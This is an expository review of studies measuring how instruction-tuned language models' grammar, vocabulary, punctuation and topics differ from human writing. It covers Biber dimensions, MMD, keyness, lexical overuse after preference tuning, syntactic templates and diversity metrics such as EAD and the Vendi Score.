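Cohen's d is the average difference divided by a standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. GPT-4o wrote this sentence with two participial clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The tuned models used such clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate, and nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to human rates on most features. Larger models were no closer to human writing than their smaller counterparts.

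Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, at 155 times. The larger tuned Llama used "unease" 63 times as often as people did and "palpable" 47 times as often. The most overused words of its base version were "bananas" (31 times) and "paperback" (30 times), which seem to come from a few texts rather than from a general style. Most of the words the tuned models overused most are ordinary in fiction, but they appeared in many other genres too.

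Reinhart and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that guesses a text's source from its grammatical features alone. It chose correctly among seven sources (the humans and the six models) 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. It mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human ones, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. Classifiers that separated humans from one model at a time typically reached 93% to 98%, even when the training and test texts came from different corpora. A simpler classifier that only adds up features did about as well for the tuned models but reached only about 75% for the base models, so base models' writing does differ from human writing, but the difference is harder to detect. These classifiers did much worse on a new genre, scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. Those trained on tuned models did somewhat better than chance, and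 those trained on base models did no better than chance.

This is strong evidence of displacement because the human and model texts continue the same openings, and the differences between them are large and appear in two corpora. The gap between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 suggests that Meta's tuning is the source, but it doesn't show which stage of tuning is responsible.

The evidence on narrowing is much weaker. Reinhart and colleagues argue that models fail to adapt to context as people do, which would be a form of narrowing, but average rates can't show whether variation has narrowed. Suppose people use participial clauses at rates of 1, 2 and 3 per 1,000 words in three genres. A model with rates of 5, 10 and 15 and another with 10 in every genre both average five times the human rate, but the first varies more across genres than people do, in absolute terms, and the second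 doesn't vary at all. High classifier accuracy doesn't show narrowing either, since a classifier can succeed because a model's texts have shifted or because they cluster tightly within the human range.

### Dimension scores in English and Czech

Milička and colleagues tested a wider set of 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, again by having each model continue human texts. They scored the English texts on Biber's six dimensions and the Czech texts on eight register dimensions that Czech linguists had derived from 137 features.

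Human texts also change as they go on. In the English corpus, the later parts scored 1.5 points lower on dimension 1 than the openings, so a model that drifted toward informational prose by that amount would simply be doing what people do. Milička and colleagues therefore compared each continuation with the human continuation, and used the change within human texts as a yardstick. For each dimension, their measure is

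b = (average of human continuation − model continuation) / (standard error of human continuation − human opening)

A b of 0 means the model matched the human average. The square root of the sum of the squared b values gives one number per model. Standard errors shrink as a corpus grows, so the same shift in style gives a larger b in a larger corpus. Values from corpora of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable.

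Besides the shift toward informational prose on dimension 1, most models moved English texts toward explicit reference on dimension 3. Both shifts fit the surplus of nominalizations that Reinhart and colleagues found. Most models also moved texts toward the non-abstract end of dimension 5, where passives are rare. This fits GPT-4o's low rate of passives. Dimensions 2 and 6 changed little. Some models reproduced the original style very closely overall, so a large shift isn't inevitable.

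Even when the shift on a dimension is small, the underlying features can still differ. Present participial clauses and past-tense verbs both load on the narrative end of dimension 2. Nieth and colleagues found that the models they tested nearly always used more present participial clauses and fewer past-tense verbs than people did. These differences partly cancel when the features are summed, which may be one reason models seem to reproduce narrative style so well.

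Differences can cancel in the same way when averaged over genres, and this matters more for measuring uniformity. Suppose human fiction scores 8 on dimension 1 and human academic prose scores −12, while a model's versions score 3 and −7. The differences are 5 and −5, so their average and b are both 0. Yet the distance between the two genres has halved, from 20 points to 10. A researcher measuring lost variety should report the scores for each genre and the spread among them. Milička and colleagues found that shifts differed by genre, but their benchmark summarizes displacement rather than spread.

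*AI Brown and AI Koditex* reports that models imitated style better in English than in Czech, probably because English dominates their training data. The Czech results are less useful for studying tuning because they don't include the base and tuned versions of the same model. The English set has both versions of Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama didn't produce usable Czech. The study's main base model was OpenAI's older davinci-002, which Milička and colleagues valued because newer base models may have learned from text that chatbots wrote. If so, a recent base model may already have some of the tuned style, and comparing it with its tuned version would understate the effect of tuning.

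### Comparing whole distributions

A measure that responds to both displacement and narrowing has to compare entire sets of texts, not only their averages. Nieth and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Each text becomes a list of 67 standardized feature rates, and a function k gives the similarity of two texts a and b:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two lists, and σ sets the scale. The function equals 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 for very different ones. Nieth and colleagues set σ from the median distance between human texts. With x for human texts and y for model texts, the squared discrepancy is

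MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sets follow the same distribution, a human text resembles a model text about as much as it resembles another human text, and the terms cancel. With large enough samples, the result is positive for any difference between the distributions, including a difference in spread or in how features combine.

In the invented example from the first section, the five human texts used "I" and "you" 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 times per 100 words. The median distance between pairs of texts is 4, so σ = 4.

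| Source | Count in each text | Difference from the human texts | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Lower mean, same spread | 0.08 |
| Model B | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | Same mean, much less spread | 0.09 |
| Model C | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | Lower mean, much less spread | 0.49 |

MMD detects the narrowing in Model B, but the value is almost the same as for Model A, so a researcher also needs a separate measure of spread to tell which kind of change has occurred.

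Nieth and colleagues applied the measure to seven tuned open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families. They prompted the models with a description of the situation, such as the speakers and topics of a conversation or a one-sentence summary of a news story, rather than a human text to continue. The models had to infer the register from this description, which is closer to how people use chatbots. The five registers were spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news. Each comparison used 600 texts of about 400 words, all from different prompts, and the human texts predate ChatGPT.

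In every register, every model's texts were much further from the human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other, for which the upper limit was about 0.0025. The models matched human conversation much less well than human how-to articles, and all seven wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones. Qwen models came closest to the human texts in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles. Model size didn't predict the ranking. Putting up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little, though it greatly improved the stories and news of the smallest Llama model. Rewording the prompt for conversations changed the distances but not the order of the models.

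To measure spread, Nieth and colleagues added up the variances of the 67 standardized features. The human total is about 67, since standardizing gives each feature a variance of 1. The models' totals were generally lower in four of the five registers, although two models matched human variety in research papers. This is direct evidence that tuned models vary their grammar less than people do within most registers. Each text came from a different prompt, so the evidence concerns diversity across prompts.

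Conversation was the exception, with more variance among the models than among people. The measure itself may be partly responsible. All seven models overused pied piping, as in "the man to whom I spoke", which is very rare in real conversation. If its standard deviation were 0.1 per 1,000 words in human conversations and 0.5 in a model's, that feature alone would contribute 25 to the model's total and 1 to the human total, and could hide lower variance in two dozen other features. Reporting the median ratio of variances as well as the total would reduce this problem.

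Nieth and colleagues left out base models because these tend not to follow instructions, so their results don't show that tuning caused the narrowing. They note that Apertus, which is usually closer to human writing than Llama 3.3, was instruction-tuned on about 4 million examples, while Llama was tuned on more than 10 million. But the two models also differ in their pretraining data and preference tuning, so this is only weak evidence that the amount of instruction tuning matters. A stronger test would apply the same measure of spread to a base model and its tuned checkpoints, with worked examples to help the base model follow the task.

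### Dense grammar in newer models

Most of these models are now one or more generations old. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5, along with five small open models. The texts came from chats, coding sessions and essays on topics set for school students. Clark and colleagues counted features that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading:

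- stacks of three or more nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites"
- object relative clauses without "that", as in "the house the builders sold"
- long distances between grammatically related words
- pairs of words that never occur together in a reference corpus

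All nine recent models used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word sequences than human writers did. Most also produced longer grammatical distances and more stacked nouns, and left out "that" more often in chats. However, the human texts don't always match the task. The chats were compared with film subtitles, and people may well write more densely to an assistant than actors speak on screen. The essays are a better match because students had written on the same topics.

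Clark and colleagues also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back with a translation program. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed roughly the same content without it. Most of the difficult features became rarer in the recent models' sentences. Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording in any text, so some of this drop would probably occur with human writing too. But the changes were small or absent for the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3 7B, which suggests that translation alone doesn't explain the large changes.

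Within the Olmo 3 family, the effects were larger in the direct-answer model than in the base model, and largest in the model that reasons before it answers. Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards short, information-rich text, whether or not it is easy to follow. When they tuned a model with a length penalty, its grammar became less like human grammar. Newer models aren't always denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

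### Does tuning always make writing more formal?

Only some of these shifts are toward formal writing. The extra nominalizations and the informational scores fit that description, but GPT-4o also used about half as many passives as people did, and passives are typical of academic prose. Leaving out "that" and turning nouns into verbs make text denser, but both are common in casual English, so a text can become denser without becoming more formal.

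In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related prediction, made before the main runs, that tuned models would answer dialect speakers more formally than equally informal users of Standard English. They used open models with checkpoints from several stages of tuning. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and rewrote each in six other varieties, including African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and Nigerian Pidgin. They also made an informal and a formal version in Standard English.

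The prediction failed. After SFT, replies to dialect speakers were more formal in only 2 of 24 combinations of model and dialect, and less formal in 4. After DPO, they were more formal in none and less formal in 19. The differences were small. For one model's replies to African American English, the difference was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the base models, replies to dialect speakers were more formal in all 20 combinations, so if anything, tuning slightly reversed a tendency to answer dialect more formally. This test compares replies to two groups of users, so it can't show whether replies became more or less formal overall.

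An earlier version of the analysis seemed to support the prediction. It used a formality score calculated from parts of speech, much like Biber's first dimension, and by that score replies were more formal after SFT in 9 of the 24 combinations. Kou and colleagues then asked a panel of people with doctoral-level training to compare 40 pairs of replies. The panel judged 25 pairs equally formal. In the other 15, the part-of-speech score matched the panel's choice 9 times, and a program trained on human judgments of formality matched it 12 times. The final results use the trained program. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but the results suggest that a grammatical score should be checked against readers' judgments before it is used to measure formality.

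Tuning had a clearer effect on how much replies changed with the user's style. Kou and colleagues define a convergence ratio as the difference between two sets of replies divided by the difference between the requests that prompted them. If informal requests contain 20 percentage points more informal features than standard ones, and the replies to them contain 1 point more, the ratio is 0.05. The ratio excludes wording that a reply copied from the request. Between SFT and DPO, the ratio for informal Standard English fell in all ten model series, and the ratio for British spelling fell in nine. In OLMo 2 7B, the British spelling ratio fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. The same model still adjusted its style to formal requests after DPO, with a ratio of 0.141.

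The change from the base model to SFT is harder to interpret because it depends on how the researcher prompts the base model. For informal English, base OLMo 2 7B had a ratio of 0.413 with the chat template but only 0.023 with a transcript-style prompt. The ratio after SFT was 0.039, which is a steep fall from the first figure but a slight rise from the second. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, since both checkpoints used the same template.

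A lower ratio means that the replies depend less on the user's style, which is a loss of diversity across prompts and not just a shift in the average. But the models could still write differently. When Kou and colleagues told the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B to reply in African American English, it used the dialect's features at about 57% of the rate in authentic texts, compared with about 1% in its default replies.

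## Measuring vocabulary and sentence structure

Biber's features mostly ignore word choice. "The committee praised the plan" and "The goblin ate the cake" have the same structure, so they score almost alike. But readers often recognize a chatbot by particular words, such as "tapestry," which GPT-4o overused in Reinhart and colleagues' corpus. Measuring such habits means comparing word counts between corpora and then checking how many texts the words come from.

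### Finding overused words

Keyness describes how unusually common a word is in one corpus compared with another. It depends on the word's count in each corpus and the total number of words in each. Suppose a tuned model and its base model each write one million words, and "underscore" appears 120 times in the tuned output and twice in the base output. "Underscore" would then have high keyness in the tuned output.

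The log ratio measures the size of the difference. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, here log₂(120 / 2) ≈ 5.9. A log ratio of 0 means the rates are equal, and each additional point doubles the ratio between them.

The log-likelihood gives the strength of the evidence that the rates differ at all. If the word were equally common in both corpora, we would expect 61 of the 122 uses in each. With O for an observed count and E for an expected one,

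LL = 2 × Σ O ln(O / E) = 2 × [120 ln(120 / 61) + 2 ln(2 / 61)] ≈ 149

For a single word, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The table adds three invented cases.

| Case | Words in each corpus | Tuned uses | Base uses | Log ratio | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Underscore" | 1 million | 120 | 2 | 5.9 | 149 |
| Same rates, larger corpora | 10 million | 1,200 | 20 | 5.9 | 1,487 |
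| "The" | 1 million | 62,000 | 60,000 | 0.05 | 33 |
| A very rare word | 1 million | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The evidence that the tuned model uses "the" more often is strong, although the difference is only 3%. The very rare word is four times as common in the tuned output, but five uses are too few to rule out chance. Linguists used to rank words mainly by log-likelihood, which puts the words with the most evidence first even when the difference is small. Andrew Hardie therefore proposed the log ratio in CASS's *Log Ratio*. However, *Measuring Keyness* notes that measures like the log ratio favor very rare words. A sensible approach is therefore to drop words with a low log-likelihood and rank the rest by log ratio.

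The log ratio and log-likelihood use only total counts. Suppose the million words of tuned output consist of 2,000 texts. The 120 uses of "underscore" might come from 110 of them, which would suggest a general habit, or from three texts about file names, where an underscore is a character. Both statistics would be the same either way. In *Distinctive words in academic writing*, Paquot and Bestgen point out that tests based on absolute frequencies can't account for variation within a corpus. Researchers should therefore also report dispersion, meaning how evenly a word occurs across the texts. The simplest measure is the share of texts that contain the word, which is 5.5% in the first case and 0.15% in the second.

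### Words that become more common after tuning

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for words that human feedback might have promoted. They split each of 9,853 abstracts from the medical database PubMed in half and had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves. Each model produced more than two million words. They then grouped forms such as "delve" and "delves" and compared how often each model used each word.

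| Word | Base, uses per million | Tuned, uses per million | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 6.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 5.6 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 4.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 4.1 |

The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these significantly more often than the human authors did in the second halves of their texts. So tuning did more than restore words that the base model had underused.

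The exact size of the largest increases is uncertain, because a rate of 0.6 per million means only one or two uses in the base corpus. Some odd words also made the list because their uses were concentrated in a few texts. "Radar" was 27 times as common after tuning because a few abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept to the subject.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, reduce this problem by checking only whether a word occurs in a window of 50 words. The window sits at the same relative position in the human, base and tuned continuations of each abstract. A text that repeats a word ten times therefore counts once, and longer texts get no extra chances. If H, B and T are the shares of human, base and tuned windows that contain the word, its score is

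min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

For shares of 5%, 6% and 15%, the score is min(10, 9) − 1 = 8 percentage points. The last term lowers the score for words that the base model already overused. If the base share were 12%, the score would be min(10, 3) − 7 = −4, even though tuning had made the overuse worse. The score is therefore good for finding new overuse but can miss existing overuse that tuning strengthens.

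Juzek and colleagues applied the method to 42,000 abstracts and six model families. The tuned models overused "suggest" by 9.3 points on average, but the base models overused it by 9.6, so tuning wasn't responsible. The words with the highest scores included "to", "these", "furthermore", "additionally" and "highlight". The tuned version was closer to human usage than the base in five of the six families when all words were counted, but further away in four when only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) were counted.

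*Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) used the same method and data and looked up the origins of the content words. In most model families, tuning shifted the balance from Germanic words toward words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance". In Llama, the share of such words rose among nouns and adverbs, but the overall share fell because the tuned model used fewer nouns and adverbs.

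Ming and colleagues suggest that the shift may be toward a language of prestige, since French came into English through the ruling class. A simpler explanation for part of the shift is that tuned models overuse nominalizations, many of which have Latin endings such as "-tion". Neither study separates the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Both used only one text per prompt, generated at temperature 0, so they show that the models' style shifted, not that it became less varied.

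### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer texts that contain the promoted words. They had the tuned Llama model write many versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version rich in the promoted words and one with few. They excluded versions with words such as "delve", which participants might have recognized as signs of AI writing. The participants came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit raters there. After Juzek and Ward excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version rich in promoted words 52.4% of the time.

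They report this difference as significant (p < 0.01), but the test treats all the choices as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a mixed-effects model with random effects for participants and pairs, which estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2. That score compares the preference with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5, an even split. The standard error is 0.016 (0.524 / 33.2), so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, and its 95% interval runs from 49% to 55%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the preference exists.

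Participants may also dislike words that stand out. They chose the richer version in 54.5% of comparisons when it didn't contain "nuanced", but in only 46.6% when it did. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

If the preference is real, preference tuning could amplify it. In the usual model of pairwise choices, a text wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is its advantage in reward. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to d = ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096. RLHF and DPO are both designed to produce a model in which each text's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the text's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. This would multiply the probability of the richer version, relative to the other, by e^(0.096/β).

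| β | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 6.8 |
| 0.02 | 122 |

A weak penalty can turn a slight preference into a very strong habit. But at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the factor of 2.6 is far too small to explain a word becoming 30 or 80 times as common, so something else would have to amplify the preference. Sampling at a low temperature could do this. If a model gives "shows" a probability of 52% and "underscores" 48%, it always writes "shows" at temperature 0, and a small shift toward "underscores" makes it always write that instead. The reward model may also exaggerate a weak pattern in the raters' choices, or developers may train new models on the output of earlier ones.

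OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this last kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with these words higher.

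OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 also contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs contain the word, some of them become training examples, and the model then uses the word even more. The company has since removed the reward and filtered its training data, so a later decline in goblins wouldn't show how much each change had contributed. The case is good evidence that a reward can spread a word well beyond its intended setting, but not that ordinary raters favor such words, since OpenAI designed this reward for one personality.

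Models from different companies punctuate very differently. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, then repeated the request with an instruction to avoid markdown, the symbols that mark headings, lists and bold type in plain text. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With markdown forbidden |
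|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, with a range from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. Freeburg argues that models learn from markdown in their training data to divide text with dashes, and that tuning then strengthens or weakens the habit. The models' essays show that dashes can remain when an instruction removes headings and lists, but not that the dashes came from markdown.

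The only comparison between a base and a tuned model used Llama 3.1 8B. The base version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version wrote none in 9,241. If both had the same underlying rate, all four would appear in the base model's texts about 5% of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Markdown features also dropped from 28 to 5, so tuning seems to have reduced both of these habits, which people associate with chatbots, in this model family.

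### Measuring the size of the vocabulary

A model can overuse "underscore" and still have a large vocabulary, so keyness can't show whether vocabulary has narrowed. The simplest measure of vocabulary is the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat" has 5 different words among 11, for a ratio of 0.45. Distinct-n applies the same idea to sequences of n words. The example has 7 different pairs of adjacent words among 10, so its distinct-2 score is 0.7.

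Both scores fall as a text gets longer, because every word adds to the total but only new words add to the count of different words. The first five words of the example have a ratio of 0.8. Raw scores can therefore make tuned answers look less varied when they are only longer.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) as a correction. EAD divides the number of different tokens, N, by the number we would expect from C random draws out of a vocabulary of V equally likely tokens:

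EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

The table uses invented counts and a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Tokens | Different tokens | Expected different tokens | Type–token ratio | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 995 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 9,516 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 63,212 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The correction helps with the largest collection but does almost nothing for the smaller ones, because a thousand random draws from 100,000 tokens produce very few repeats, whereas real writers repeat "the" and "of" constantly. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed stable across text lengths in large conversational datasets such as film subtitles, but fell with length on Twitter. They advise checking how EAD behaves on similar texts before using it. They also asked crowdworkers to rate the diversity of ten dialogue systems. EAD correlated with these ratings slightly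 better than distinct-1 did, at 0.70 versus 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 versus 0.56 on another.

Karouzos and colleagues use EAD for the Olmo 3 checkpoints, averaging it over sequences of one to five tokens and setting V to the size of the model's vocabulary. For sixteen answers of 300 tokens each, or 4,800 tokens in total, and a V of 100,000, the formula gives an expected count of 4,687 different tokens, so the correction is only about 2%. For sets of this size, it is safer to cut all answers to the same length, or to average the type–token ratio over windows of, say, 100 words.

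The ratio of different words to total words also depends on whether the researcher scores each text separately or pools them. If a model writes the same 100-word text ten times, using 70 different words, each copy has a ratio of 0.70, but the pooled ratio is 70 / 1,000 = 0.07. Only the pooled ratio reflects the repetition across texts.

### Repeated sentence patterns

Texts can also share sentence patterns without sharing many words. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have only "a" in common, but both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun, a preposition, an article, an adjective and a noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) call such a repeated pattern a syntactic template. Their program labels each word's part of speech and finds the 100 most common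 label sequences in all the texts from one source. They then count how many texts contain at least one template and calculate the number of templates per word.

The table shows their results for templates of six words in three kinds of summary. The ranges cover nine tuned models.

| Summaries of | Human texts with a template | Model texts with a template | Templates per word, human | Templates per word, models |
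|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89–100% | 0.040 | 0.041–0.151 |
| News | 36% | 83–97% | 0.013 | 0.024–0.042 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 67–100% | 0.049 | 0.011–0.052 |

The first two columns of percentages exaggerate the difference, because a longer summary has more chances to contain a template. Per word, the models still used about two to three times as many templates as people did in news summaries. In film summaries, three of the nine models exceeded the human rate by less than a tenth. In medical summaries, which are formulaic even when people write them, seven of the nine were below the human rate. About 97% of the film summaries by OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, contained a template at every temperature and top-p setting tested.

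Most of these patterns come from pretraining. Shaib and colleagues found about 75% of OLMo's templates among the 50,000 most common sequences in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The model could also already predict the templates well at its first saved checkpoint. Tuning could still make a model use them more often, and counting them at each later checkpoint would show whether it does.

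### Two generations of models under a formal grammar

Part-of-speech labels are coarse. For example, they treat "sleeps" and "undermines" alike, although only "undermines" needs an object. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) used the English Resource Grammar, a large set of handwritten rules based on Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, a theory in which words and phrases carry detailed constraints on what they can combine with. A parser using this grammar identifies the constructions in each sentence and gives every word a lexical type, such as "verb that takes a noun phrase as its object". Gude and colleagues calculated the Shannon and Simpson indices for both constructions and lexical types. Their "lexical diversity" is therefore the variety of lexical types, not the size of the vocabulary.

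One study compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. The older models were base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. The newer ones were tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and Mistral, along with GPT-4o. The human paragraphs from 2023 and 2025 had nearly the same diversity. Human writers used a wider variety of grammatical constructions than any model, and the newer models used a narrower variety than the older ones. Lexical diversity fell more sharply between the older and newer models, from above the human level to below it.

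Gude and colleagues suggest that the newer models avoid specifics. Human news has more proper names, measurements and clauses reporting what somebody said, while the newer models more often use general nouns with adjectives and add-on phrases such as "killing all on board". The models' sentences also vary less in length.

| Source | Average tokens per sentence | Sentences of up to 15 tokens | Sentence fragments |
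|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 22 | 32–33% | 12–13% |
| Older base models | 18–19 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Newer tuned models | 26–30 | 1–4% | 2% |

But these differences can't be attributed to tuning, because the two groups also differ in generation, family and prompt. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones were instructed to write a paragraph of two or three sentences as a professional journalist, which could easily have removed many of the fragments and short sentences. Even the closest match compares two different versions of Mistral 7B with different prompts. A better test would give the same headlines to the base and tuned versions of one model, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, and use worked examples to get paragraphs of similar length from both.

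## Measuring the range of topics and ideas

To measure whether a model keeps writing about the same subjects, a researcher has to decide when two texts are about the same thing. Scores for register and sentence structure can't show this, because two news stories can be written in the same style and report different events. Topic models group texts by shared vocabulary, embeddings compare numerical estimates of their meaning, and inventories list specific items they contain, such as names, places, plot events or arguments.

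### Topic models

The most common topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes that each text mixes a few topics and that each topic makes certain words more likely, such as "ship" and "harbor" for one topic and "oven" and "butter" for another. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the program finds the topics and mixtures that best explain the words in all the texts.

The range of a collection is the Shannon index of the topics' average shares across its texts. The researcher averages the shares before calculating the index, because the order changes the result. Suppose one text is entirely about ships and another entirely about cooking. The average shares are 50% each, which gives two effective topics. Calculating the index for each text and then averaging would give an index of 0, or one effective topic, because neither text mixes topics.

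*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies long conversations between models by calculating the index within each text. With 20 topics, the average index fell from 25% to 13% of its maximum over the conversations, which corresponds to a drop from about 2.1 to 1.5 topics in each stretch of ten rounds. Each stretch became more focused, but the index alone doesn't measure whether different conversations ended up on the same subject.

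A researcher comparing a base model with a tuned one should fit a single topic model to equal numbers of texts from both, because topics from separate fits don't correspond to each other. Reading the top words of each topic also helps, since a topic made of words like "additionally" and "crucial" reflects style rather than subject.

Topics can also be too coarse. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) fitted ten topics to the stories in Olmo 3's tuning data. Stories with the names and settings that chatbots favor, such as lighthouses, were spread across the ten topics instead of forming their own. A researcher who relied on these topics would have missed the repetition. Yun and colleagues instead had GPT-4o name one topic, place or title for each text and calculated the entropy of those labels. This gives finer categories, but the researcher has to merge labels that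 mean the same thing, such as "fishing village" and "seaside town".

### Average distance between embeddings

Embeddings make it possible to compare texts without sorting them into categories. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖a‖ is the square root of a · a. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0. The diversity of a collection is the average of 1 − cos(a, b) over all pairs. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) halves this distance to keep it between 0 and 1, so the same collection can score 0.4 in one study and 0.2 in another. It also warns that noisy or irrelevant text raises the score.

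Similarity scores are hard to interpret without reference points. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that gave different ideas to the same prompt. An average of 0.8 is therefore only about a third of the way from the score for different ideas to the score for identical texts, though it may look close to repetition.

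Average similarity also doesn't show whether one kind of output dominates a collection. Suppose two metaphors of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9 and two of different kinds have 0.5. If 85% of the metaphors use a river and 15% use a thief, the average similarity is about 0.8. A collection with no dominant kind, in which every pair has a similarity of 0.8, would get the same score.

### The Vendi Score

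Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the effective number to texts that nobody has sorted into kinds. Their method starts with a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair among n texts, with 1 for each text compared with itself. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ, show how much of the collection lies along each of n independent directions. For a suitable similarity function, such as the cosine, they are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can play the part that topic shares play in the Shannon index:

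Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

When two texts have a similarity of 0.8, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, and e^0.325 is 1.38. The two texts are as varied as 1.38 completely different ones.

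When a collection is already varied, the Vendi Score reflects added variety better than average distance does. For example, a large collection might consist of equal groups, with identical texts within each group and nothing in common between groups. With 2, 4 and 8 groups, the average distance is about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88, so each doubling adds less. The Vendi Score equals the number of groups, so it doubles each time.

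However, the Vendi Score doesn't count ideas. If sixteen answers to one prompt each had a different idea but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi Score would be only 3.9. The score also can't exceed the number of texts and depends on the embedding model, so two collections are comparable only if they are the same size and use the same embedding model.

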